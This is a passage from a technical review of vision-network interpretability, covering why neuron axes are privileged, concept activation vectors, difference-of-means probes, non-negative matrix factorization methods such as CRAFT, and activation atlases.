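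This would change the overlap model used earlier to explain why random directions can look meaningful. In that model, features had random directions, so the features a random direction happened to match were unrelated. If related features point in similar directions, a direction that happens to match one also matches the others, and its top images are more likely to share a theme. An optimized picture may then show something like "winter", even though the network has no single feature for it. However, Prieto and colleagues studied text, and their compressed layer has no ReLU, so their result doesn't show where such clusters lie relative to neurons.

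### Moving the privileged directions

If the activation function causes alignment, changing the directions it acts on should move the features. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, built activation functions that apply tanh along a chosen set of directions instead of the neuron axes, in one example giving a layer of 24 neurons 48 privileged directions. Bird used these functions in small autoencoders trained on MNIST and CIFAR images and examined the compressed middle layer. To rule out other causes, Bird used no normalization or regularization and trained the networks using gradient descent with momentum. There was also no activation function before the middle layer, so any clustering there had to come from the learned weights.

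To measure how many activation vectors point in a given direction, the method sweeps a cone through a full circle in the plane spanned by two privileged directions and records the share of activation vectors inside it at each angle. In the 24-neuron example, the cone included every vector within about 26 degrees of its centre (a cosine of at least 0.9). Fewer than one in a million random vectors would fall inside a cone that narrow.

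Before training, the counts were very low. After training, they rose and fell as the cone turned, peaking at the privileged directions. In some planes the counts varied by about 90% of the dataset, while in many others they barely changed, so the activations gathered around only some of the privileged directions. When the activation function privileged other directions, Bird found no alignment with the neuron axes. This is good evidence that neurons are special only because of the function applied to them.

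The experiment measures where activation vectors cluster, not what they mean. Bird notes that alignment over the whole dataset suggests, but does not prove, that neurons represent single concepts. A later paper, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), points out that the experiment never compared these activation functions with one that treats all directions alike, so it could not show whether the clustering depends on privileged directions. The networks were also much smaller than those used in feature visualization.

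### Batch normalization

Other parts of a network also treat coordinates separately, and one of them, batch normalization, seems to reduce interpretability. Zhou and colleagues trained variants of AlexNet on Places205 and counted the concepts that the networks' neurons detect. Three retrainings from different random weights gave similar counts. Adding batch normalization to every convolutional layer raised accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly lowered the number of detectors.

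They suggest that batch normalization "whitens" each layer's activations, which lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training, and that this may destroy interpretability much as random rotation did in the experiment. They offered this explanation as an intuition and did not test it.

One problem with this explanation is that batch normalization does not mix channels or remove correlations between them, as true whitening would. It subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by that channel's standard deviation. Multiplying a channel by a positive number commutes with the ReLU, so the same axes remain privileged. One could test the explanation by rotating the layer in the normalized network. If normalization had already acted like a rotation, a further rotation should remove few detectors.

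Comparisons between architectures don't settle what effect batch normalization has. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, which use it, had more unique detectors than VGG-16, which in its original form does not. But VGG had the most detectors relative to its number of units. The networks also differ in many other ways.

### Adam and outlier coordinates

The optimizer can also favour some axes. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so on the first step every weight moves by the same amount. If the gradient for two weights is $(3, 0.1)$, plain gradient descent moves along $(3, 0.1)$, but Adam moves along $(1,1)$. If the same two weights are described using axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(2.19, 2.05)$. Adam again moves by equal amounts along both axes, but this step is $(1.41, 0)$ in the original axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the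 choice of axes, while plain gradient descent would take the same step in either description.

This became relevant to interpretability through transformers, in which each layer reads a vector called the residual stream and adds the result of its computation back to it. The layers read from and write to the stream through full matrices, so rotating the stream and the matrices together leaves the function unchanged. In theory, the stream's coordinates should therefore have no special meaning. Yet researchers had found coordinates in language models with values up to 20 times larger than any other.

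Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for privileged axes in a 200-million-parameter language model at Anthropic. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values somewhere in the test text. As a more general measure, they used kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian. A single coordinate 20 times the standard deviation of the others would raise the kurtosis of a 1,280-entry vector from 3 to about 74. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values belonged to the original axes.

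They then tested possible causes one at a time:

- Layer normalization, which rescales each vector and is the one step of the forward pass that depends slightly on the axes. A version without this dependence left the tails at least as heavy.
- Rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Rotating the finished model, whose normalization no longer depended on the axes, changed its loss by a tiny amount, less than the variation between training runs.
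- The basis in which the layers compute. They trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the residual stream and all the layers. It performed as well as the original. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, and the heavy tails appeared on the layers' side of the rotation.

In the last experiment, the outliers followed the axes in which the model stored its weights, which are the axes Adam treats separately. When each layer had a different rotation, only small tails remained. The three researchers tentatively concluded that Adam was responsible but did not rule out another mechanism.

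A direct comparison of optimizers supports them. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, Adam produced a kurtosis more than 100 above the Gaussian value. When the same model was trained by gradient descent with momentum, the kurtosis stayed close to the Gaussian value throughout. Gradient descent with momentum took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is one reason the test used such a small model.

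None of this shows that the outlier coordinates are interpretable. Kurtosis measures whether a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and a coordinate can be large without representing any concept. Adam can't explain the older findings about neurons in image networks either, since the original AlexNet and GoogLeNet were trained by gradient descent with momentum.

### Two kinds of coordinate in a vision transformer

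Vision transformers have some activation spaces with a privileged basis and some without. In ViT-B/16, the residual stream holds a 768-entry vector for each image patch. The feed-forward (MLP) layers expand this vector to 3,072 values and apply an activation function to each value separately. The 3,072 feed-forward neurons therefore form a privileged basis, for the same reason that neurons in a convolutional network do. The 768 coordinates of the residual stream are not privileged, except to the extent that layer normalization and Adam make them so.

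This division fits what Ghiasi and colleagues found in 2022. They got readable pictures for feed-forward neurons but mostly noise for keys, queries and values, which are linear readings of the stream with no activation function applied to each entry. But the feed-forward layer also has four times as many entries, so superposition may be less severe there, and either difference could explain the result. The visualization method may matter too, as Fel and colleagues' later MACO pictures of channels inside another vision transformer suggest, so a noisy picture does not prove that a coordinate is meaningless. A rotation test at both sites would separate these explanations. If the privileged-basis argument is right, rotation should make feed-forward neurons less interpretable and hardly affect the stream's coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues' result for ConvNeXt, whose blocks also end without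 an activation function, fits this prediction.

Another experiment suggests that the stream's coordinates are partly inherited from its early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one vision transformer on ImageNet, then trained a second that reused the first few blocks, frozen, with new random weights in the later blocks. Sharing only two blocks made the later coordinates of the two networks match much better, probably because every later block adds to a vector whose coordinates the early blocks have already fixed. So the axes can be consistent within a network, and even between networks that share early blocks, without being meaningful.

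Outlier coordinates could distort comparisons with random directions at this site. If 767 of 768 coordinates are about equal in size and the other is 20 times larger, that one coordinate accounts for about a third of the activation vector's squared length and, on average, about a third of a random direction's squared score. If vision transformers have such coordinates, and their values vary between images, pictures of many different random directions may all contain whatever raises those coordinates.

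The network does read from specific directions in the stream, but they are not the stream's coordinates. A feed-forward neuron's value before the activation function is $w \cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the stream vector after normalization and $w$ is the neuron's row of input weights. Visualizing the neuron therefore means visualizing the readout direction $w$ in the stream. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 such directions per layer in a space of 768 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. The output layer's weights for each class are also readout directions. Guda proposes a related sense of "privileged" for language models, in which the reference direction is the one for the word the model is about to predict. That direction lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions along which activations vary most, so an algorithm that selects only for large variance would miss it.

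## How are directions found from labelled examples?

If features lie near the neuron axes but rarely on them, finding a particular feature's direction requires another method. One option is to pick a concept, such as stripes, collect images that show it, and find how their activations differ from those of other images.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into a simple procedure:

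1. Collect photographs that show the concept and a second set of random photographs. Thirty images per concept from a search engine were enough in some of their tests.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations $h$ of one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which means finding weights $v$ and a constant $b$ such that $h \cdot v + b$ is positive for the concept images and negative for the random ones.
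4. Take $v$ as the direction. The classifier's boundary is the hyperplane where $h \cdot v + b = 0$, and $v$ is at right angles to it, pointing to the concept's side.

The weight vector of a linear classifier trained on labelled examples is called a concept activation vector. For a convolutional layer, the classifier takes the block of activations as one long vector, which has 100,352 entries for mixed4c, so it can give the same neuron different weights at different positions. To get a direction with one entry per neuron, each neuron's weight must be the same at every position, which amounts to training on activations summed over the image.

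The vectors are mainly used to test whether a concept influences a prediction. If $g_k(h)$ is the network's score for class $k$ given the activation $h$, and $v$ is the concept's vector, then $\nabla g_k(h) \cdot v$ measures how that score changes when the activation moves slightly in the direction $v$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive.

Kim and colleagues checked in two ways that their vectors matched the intended concepts. First, they sorted photographs by the cosine between each photograph's activations and a vector. Among photographs of stripes, the three closest to the vector for "CEO" showed pinstripes. Second, they used GoogLeNet to optimize images from a random start to maximize the activation along a vector, for concepts such as knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies. They concluded that the resulting pictures reflect the concepts.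 These pictures are weak evidence, because a viewer who knows that a picture is supposed to show a husky will tend to find one. Kim and colleagues reported no ratings and no comparable pictures for vectors trained on random photographs.

A classifier returns a vector for any two sets of images, and activations have so many entries that it can almost always separate a few dozen images perfectly. "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" therefore trained each vector many times, typically 500, against different sets of random images, and kept the concept only if the average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. A vector unrelated to the class should score near 0.5 because it raises the class score about as often as it lowers it. In GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a, for example, vectors for "dotted" gave high TCAV scores for zebras, and the test removed them.

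This safeguard is incomplete because all 500 runs use the same concept images. Even if those images had nothing in common, their accidental features would shift every run's score the same way, so the average could differ from 0.5. A stricter control would also replace the concept images with random ones and compare the two sets of scores.

Kim and colleagues found better support for TCAV scores in an experiment with a known answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores of the picture and caption vectors closely matched these results.

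### How many neurons does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used labels to compare single neurons with mixtures. They took the Broden images and the activation thresholds from *Network Dissection*, but let every neuron in the layer contribute to the outline of a concept:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \,\mathbb{1}[h_k > T_k]\Big).$$

The bracket is 1 if neuron $k$ exceeds its threshold $T_k$ at a position and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Positions with a value above ½ belong to the predicted outline. Fong and Vedaldi also trained weights on each neuron's average activation to predict whether an image contains the concept. In both tasks they compared the mixture with the best single neuron on images they had not used for training.

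The table shows the share of concepts for which the mixture did at least as well as the best neuron in AlexNet:

| Layer | Outlining the concept | Detecting its presence |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The mixtures' average scores were two to four times those of the best neurons in networks trained with class labels, and five to six times in networks trained without them. Most failures came from concepts with very few training images or, for outlining, from objects that fill less than 1% of the image, so these failures aren't evidence that single neurons are better for those concepts.

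To find out how many neurons a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the neurons with the largest weights and retrained. In conv5, which has 256 neurons, outlining a concept worked best with 8 neurons for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Detecting whether a concept was present took about 15 neurons for scenes and up to about 50 for most other categories. *Net2Vec*'s figure of 16 for objects has become a standard setting, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses it for a sparse version of the method.

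These numbers fit the idea that features lie near the axes, since an equal mixture of 16 neurons has a cosine of 0.25 with each of their axes, compared with about 0.06 for a random direction. Neurons that outlined a concept well on their own also tended to get larger weights, and in conv3 and later layers this correlation was significant for about 80% of concepts. But concepts share neurons. For example, one conv5 neuron responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it contributes to all three concepts.

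The direction also depends on what the weights were trained to do. When they were trained to outline a concept in an image, the directions closest to "dog" were those for "cat" (a cosine of 0.81) and "horse", which look similar to dogs. When they were trained to detect whether the concept was present, the closest were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw", which are parts of dogs and appear in the same photographs.

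Adding and subtracting the vectors also gives plausible results. The concept closest to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky". The evidence here is that "sky" ranked first, since its cosine similarity was only 0.17, below the roughly 0.2 expected from the best of 682 random directions.

The outlining weights apply to on-off signals, so increasing a neuron's activation beyond its threshold doesn't change the outline. But the increase keeps raising the score in the dot product $h \cdot w$, so the weights can't be used unchanged as a target for feature visualization.

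### Why classifier weights can mislead

A classifier's weights are a readout direction, and a good readout often includes neurons that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose neuron 1 responds to stripes but foliage inhibits it, and neuron 2 responds only to foliage. Four photographs give these activations:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stripes, no foliage | 5 | 0 | 5 |
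| B: stripes, foliage | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C: no stripes, no foliage | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D: no stripes, foliage | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The sum of neurons 1 and 2 detects stripes cleanly, though neither neuron does so alone. The best separating boundary has weights $(1,1)$, because neuron 2 cancels the effect of foliage on neuron 1. But the striped photographs contain no more foliage than the others. On average, stripes change the activation from $(1,1)$ to $(4,1)$, so the concept adds $(3,0)$, a change in neuron 1 only.

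In 2014 Haufe and colleagues made this argument about classifiers trained on brain recordings. They distinguished the filter, meaning the weights that extract a signal, from the pattern, meaning the way the signal shows up in the measurements. (A filter in this sense is a classifier's weight vector, not a convolutional filter.) Brain researchers now routinely convert one into the other. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the formula, which for a single concept is

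$$a = \frac{\Sigma\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(h \cdot w)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.25\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the sum is also 2.25, so $a = (1, 0)$ and the foliage neuron's component is zero. Up to scale, this calculation undoes the whitening that turns an encoding direction into a readout direction.

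The better of the two vectors for feature visualization depends on the objective. A cosine-weighted objective should use the pattern $(1,0)$, because the classifier's weights $(1,1)$ would reward a picture that activates the foliage neuron as much as the stripe neuron. With the dot product, the classifier's weights are a sound choice as long as the image stays within the range of natural activations, where the foliage cancels out. But an optimizer can leave that range and reach an activation such as $(0, 10)$, which scores 10 on the classifier's weights, twice as much as either striped photograph, even though only the foliage neuron is active.

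### Measuring the difference

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied Haufe's argument to concept vectors. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. They reversed this and predicted each neuron's activation from the label, which gives

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h, t]}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where $t$ is the label and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. With only two labels, "concept" and "no concept", this reduces to the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The reversal also fixes a problem of scale. If one neuron's activations become ten times larger, its entry in the pattern grows tenfold, as it should, but its weight in an unpenalized logistic classifier shrinks to a tenth.

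They tested the vectors on images where they controlled the concept: timestamps added to photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and parts of computer-generated birds. They found the true direction for each image by comparing its activations with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and for all three datasets, the difference of means had a significantly higher cosine with the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. The classifier was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, since it and the true direction both measure what changes when the concept is added.

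A practical test avoids this problem. Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16 on lesion images in which only melanomas carried timestamps, so the network used the timestamp as a shortcut. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its sensitivity along a concept vector and tested it on images that all had timestamps. Accuracy rose from 28% to between 30% and 37% when the vector came from the weights of any of four kinds of classifier. It rose to 69% when the vector was the difference of means, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 80%.

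Results for other networks were less clear. For ResNet18 on the X-rays, the difference of means reached 67%, compared with 74% for the best classifier. On clean lesion images, the difference of means lowered ResNet18's accuracy by eight points. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

*ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a prediction, also uses the difference of means, on the grounds that it is less sensitive to perturbations than classifier weights.

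### Correlated concepts

The difference of means removes foliage in the example because foliage is equally common with and without stripes. Suppose the dataset contained only photographs B and C, so that every striped object stood among leaves. The difference would then be $(3,2) - (2,0) = (1,2)$, which is mostly foliage, and a classifier trained on these two photographs would find the same direction. Adding photographs like A and D to the training data can correct the classifier's direction, but the difference of means changes much less if only a few are added.

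Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how common this problem is. For each of 148 kinds of object in Broden, they trained a classifier on ResNet50 activations from 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images that the classifier had wrongly labelled as containing the object, and trained a second classifier to recognize those images. The second classifier's training images never contained the object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

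Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the first classifier's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. This is a little overstated, because wrongly accepted images can resemble the object itself. Images wrongly accepted as "dog" apparently shared features of other living animals. But the optimized pictures support their conclusion. The picture for "car" appeared to show vegetation and road, and both became much fainter when the researchers removed the component that the two vectors share. Pictures for boats contained water, and those for horses contained grass or hay.

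They also replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, where guessing gives 50%:

| How the vector was found | Original images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Fitted to the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Fitted to the outline, equal weights at all positions | 72.8% | 60.7% |

Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But the vectors trained on outlines lost far less accuracy, and their pictures contained fewer background features. These vectors were biased toward textures, such as shiny metal for cars.

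In these experiments, replacing the classifier with the difference of means did not improve the pictures. The two methods usually gave indistinguishable results, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues left the difference of means out of their figures. With ten training images, the vectors were almost identical, probably because a classifier can't learn from so few examples which neurons cancel out which others. Optimized pictures also did not reveal some errors in the vectors. Many vectors for "building" responded to the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because sky appears there in outdoor scenes, and this was easy to see only on a map of where each vector responds.

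The directions still had some meaning. Moving activations along any of the "dog" vectors raised the scores of dog breeds in about 70% of cases, compared with close to 50% for most other classes.

Researchers now run similar checks on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *Line of Sight* (2025) warns that a classifier can find features that have no effect on the model's output. It tests for an effect by adding a difference of means to the activations of every image patch and checking whether the caption changes to the new concept. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares classifiers trained for the same concept, such as the number of objects, on different kinds of images. If the classifiers have found the concept rather than a detail of one image set, their weights should have high cosine similarity.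 *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) derives concept vectors from both classifiers and average activations to avoid relying on either method alone.

### Only what someone labelled

Like *Network Dissection*, all these methods require a person to name the concept first, so they miss any feature that nobody labelled. One label can also cover several features. If a network represented dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, a classifier for "dog" would return one direction somewhere between the two, and a visualization of that direction might match neither.

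Knowing the label also makes errors harder to notice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers often scrutinize directions found without labels, because they have to work out what those directions mean, but rarely question a direction that already has a label.

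## How do matrix factorization and activation atlases choose directions?

Directions can also come from the activations themselves, without anyone naming a concept first. Matrix factorization splits activation vectors into a few recurring parts, and an activation atlas averages similar vectors. People interpret the resulting directions afterwards.

### Factoring one photograph

GoogLeNet's layer mixed4c has 512 neurons. Each can have its own picture, but 512 pictures are too many to look through to understand one photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses non-negative matrix factorization to find groups of neurons whose activations rise and fall together, and suggests treating each group as one unit.

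The method starts by unfolding the cube of activations into a matrix $A$, with one row for each position in the image and one column for each neuron. For mixed4c this matrix has 196 rows and 512 columns. The algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0, \; W \ge 0.$$

The researcher chooses the number of groups $r$, and the algorithm minimizes the squared differences between the two sides. Each of the $r$ columns of $W$ has 512 entries and is a direction in activation space. The matching column of $U$ has 196 entries, which give the group's strength at each position. Arranged in a 14×14 grid, these entries show where in the photograph the group is active. The researcher optimizes an image for the group's column of $W$ to see what the group stands for.

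Here is an invented example with four positions and three neurons. The neurons respond to fur, fine lines and green, and the positions show a dog's head, its flank, the lawn, and its paws in the grass:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the last matrix are the two directions. The first, $(2,1,0)$, is "dog", and the second, $(0,1,3)$, is "grass". The paws contain one unit of each. The fine-lines neuron is part of both directions because hair and blades of grass both have fine lines. A picture of that neuron alone could show dog, grass or a blend, whereas the two directions separate them.

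With six groups, mixed4c needs $6 \times (196 + 512) = 4{,}248$ numbers instead of 100,352. The groups describe only the photograph they came from, so each new photograph needs its own factorization. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also points out that one can factor the gradients, which gives groups that would change the network's output, or the attributions (activation times gradient), which gives groups that produced the current output.

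### Why the parts have no negative entries

Without the constraint, the standard factorization is the singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis. In the example, it finds directions proportional to $(1,\ 0.71,\ 0.63)$ and $(1,\ {-0.02},\ {-1.57})$. These also rebuild the matrix exactly, but they are harder to interpret because the first blends dog and grass and the second is roughly "fur minus green".

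No image patch can produce an activation along the second direction, because a ReLU layer outputs no negative values. The closest possible activation is fur alone, which has a cosine of 0.54 with that direction. The sign of such a direction is also arbitrary, so one could equally optimize for its opposite and get a picture of green without fur.

If neither $U$ nor $W$ has negative entries, groups can only add to one another. Each strength then measures how much of its group is present, and some activation can in principle point exactly along each direction. The groups represent the activations less efficiently than unconstrained ones would, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports, without measurements, that they "seem more independent and semantically meaningful". The method does not carry over directly to the patch vectors in a vision transformer's residual stream, because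 those can have negative entries.

The columns of $W$ are encoding directions, because the factorization rebuilds an activation by adding them up. To find the strengths in a new image, one keeps $W$ fixed and searches for the non-negative strengths that together rebuild the activation best. In the example, this attributes the lawn's fine lines to the grass group. A dot product with a single column does not account for the other groups, so the lawn patch $(0,1,3)$ has a dot product of 1 with "dog" although its strength for that group is zero. Any fine lines raise the plain dot product with "dog", so the cosine-weighted objective is better for optimizing an image to show one of these directions.

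### How many groups?

With a single group, the best direction in the example is $(1,\ 0.71,\ 0.63)$, and its picture would show a dog and grass together. It leaves 27% of the total squared activation unexplained. Two groups fit the activations exactly. A third group can't improve the fit, but the algorithm might still return one, such as $(2,2,3)$ for paws in grass, which is the sum of the other two.

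In real layers, the error usually keeps falling as $r$ grows, and broad groups tend to split into narrower ones. A "dog" group, for example, might split into ears, snout and fur. A smaller $r$ therefore gives a shorter list of directions but loses more information.

With as many groups as neurons (512), one solution is to make each group a single neuron and set $U = A$. This solution has no negative entries and no error, so a good fit cannot show that other directions are better than neurons. With few groups, the algorithm has to combine neurons because it doesn't have enough directions to give each neuron its own.

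Even with few groups, the answer may not be unique. In the example, the patches that show only dog and only lawn determine the two directions. If the photograph contained only the patches $(4,3,3)$ and $(2,2,3)$, which both mix dog and grass, the groups "dog" and "grass" would still rebuild them exactly, but so would $(4,3,3)$ and $(2,2,3)$ themselves, used as directions. The method can reliably separate two things only if they sometimes appear apart. Directions from labelled examples had the same problem.

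### From one photograph to a class

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) extended the factorization to all the images that a network assigns to one class, correctly or not, so the directions can also explain mistakes. For example, a ResNet50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential directions seemed to stand for dirt and for ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

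The procedure takes random crops of the selected images, enlarges them to the network's input size and runs them through the network. It averages each neuron's activation over all positions, so every crop becomes one row of $A$, then factors $A$ into 25 groups. People interpret a group by looking at the crops in which it is strongest. For "chain saw", the most relevant groups appeared to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Several of these only accompany chain saws in photographs.

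Late layers often merge several things into one group. When a group is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that group is strongest and factors their activations in an earlier layer, which splits the group into sub-concepts.

To rank the groups, CRAFT multiplies their strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and measures how much of the variation in the class score comes from each group. Fel and colleagues removed groups in this order, and the class score fell faster than when they removed them in order of TCAV score, so the network's output depends on the directions ranked highest.

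They also measured whether the explanations help people predict a network's decisions. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with explanations, then predicted the network's output for seven new images without explanations. The score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had no explanations, so 1 means no benefit. ACE, an earlier method, cuts images into segments and clusters their activations.

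| Task | Best heatmap method | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The first task tests whether people can spot a bias in the network. In the second session, participants reached 97% accuracy with CRAFT, compared with 66% without explanations. The advantage on leaves is small. No method helped on foxes, and the concept-based ones may have hurt. The participant counts cover only the three concept-based conditions, so the other scores probably come from an earlier run of the same benchmark.

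A second experiment tested whether the groups are coherent. Participants saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different group of the same class. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and lay people 61%. With sub-concepts, experts were right 75% of the time and lay people 67%, but only the increase for lay people was statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with its sub-concept or with the larger group, both experts and lay people chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time.

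None of these tests included neurons. Colin and colleagues did test them, and people did better with factored directions than with the neurons they came from. The CRAFT tests show that the groups are coherent well above chance, but some of that coherence may not depend on training. When Fel and colleagues ran the method on a network with random weights, it still returned groups, based mainly on colour.

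CRAFT also optimizes an image for each direction $w$, using the dot product multiplied by the cosine. The cosine's odd exponent causes no sign problem because neither $h$ nor $w$ has negative entries. The CRAFT paper shows these images beside the matching crops for chain saws, English springers and golf balls, and reports that they reflect the same concepts. The researchers judged this themselves while looking at the crops. They also warn that some groups are hard to name and may invite confirmation bias. The intruder test used crops, so it does not show whether the optimized images are as easy to interpret. Görgün and colleagues later made VITAL images for the five most important CRAFT directions of several classes.

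The non-uniqueness problem also remains. The CRAFT paper acknowledges that its algorithm may return different solutions, but reports little variation between runs in how the class score responds when groups are removed or restored. Two different sets of directions could give similar results on this test, so the small variation is only indirect evidence that the directions themselves are stable.

### Ten thousand directions for a whole dataset

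Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, applied the approach to all of ImageNet's training images at once. They extracted 10,000 directions from the next-to-last layer of a ResNet50, about five times as many as the layer has neurons, to allow for superposition. With that many directions allowed, the neuron directions alone would fit the activations perfectly, so the directions found must depend on additional constraints or on where the optimization starts.

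The researchers measured how complex each direction is by testing how early in the network a linear readout can predict its strength. Because 10,000 directions are too many to inspect, they clustered the directions into 150 groups with K-means and made optimized pictures for 30 of the groups. The simple directions were mostly colours such as those of grass and sky, blurred backgrounds, and lines, while the complex ones were parts such as ears, and structured objects. Directions that could be predicted early in the network tended to matter more for its decisions. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and report no human ratings for it.

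### The activation atlas

The atlas doesn't try to split activations into parts. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* takes the combinations of neurons that photographs actually produce and makes a picture for each common one. It builds the map in five steps:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and record the activation vector at one random position in each, away from the edges.
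2. Reduce the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep vectors that are close in activation space close together on the plane.
3. Draw a grid over the plane.
4. Average the original 512-entry vectors (for mixed4c) that fall in each cell $C$: $\; v_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} h_i$.
5. Optimize an image for each $v_C$, with the cosine-weighted objective and whitening, and place it in its cell.

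UMAP only determines which activations to average, and the resulting directions are in the full activation space. To label each cell, the researchers estimate each activation's effect on class $c$ as $h \cdot \nabla_h \mathrm{logit}_c$, where the logit is the network's raw score for the class. They average these estimates over the cell and print the class with the highest average.

In the atlas of mixed4c, animal heads occupy one corner. The pictures below them show fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then ground without animals, which gradually becomes beach and open water. Text, people and fruit have separate regions. The labels in the water region include "starfish" and "sea lion" even though the pictures show no animals, so the network appears to use water as evidence for sea creatures.

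Atlases of other layers show how the directions change with depth. The early layer mixed3b has mostly textures and simple patterns. Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals, which later layers divide into clearer regions. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, sand and water appear combined in one picture.

The method usually needs fewer than one million activations, and 100,000 were often enough. The researchers also tried K-means, which averages activations that are close in the full space and so avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional layout. They found the pictures of its centres "subjectively worse and less interpretable". Two other clustering methods did no better.

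This seems to conflict with Klindt and colleagues' finding that K-means directions were more interpretable than neurons, but they did not compare K-means with averages from a two-dimensional grid. They also scored the similarity of top photographs in a small network, whereas the atlas researchers judged optimized pictures by eye and published no ratings. The grid also has a practical advantage, because its cells can be made smaller as a reader zooms in while the map's layout stays the same.

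### Patches suggested by the atlas

A picture can look plausible even if the network doesn't use what it shows. To test whether the network does, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* built smaller atlases from only the activations that contribute to a chosen class. For two similar classes, it placed each activation horizontally according to how much more it supports one class than the other.

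Unexpected features appeared at the edges of these maps. In the map comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side contained a round, shiny metal object whose strongest label was "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using a locomotive detector to recognize air tanks. In the map comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", a picture on the shark side had "baseball" as its top label, probably because red stitching on white leather resembles teeth and pink gums. Noodles distinguished "wok" from "frying pan".

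The researchers then pasted matching photographs into real images. Adding a small baseball to an image of a grey whale changed the prediction to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches switched the prediction to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images, and in about 1 in 2 when each patch was at its most effective size and in whichever corner worked best. OpenAI, which developed the atlas with Google researchers, reported success rates in its summary of 45% for noodles and up to 93% for the most effective human-designed patches.

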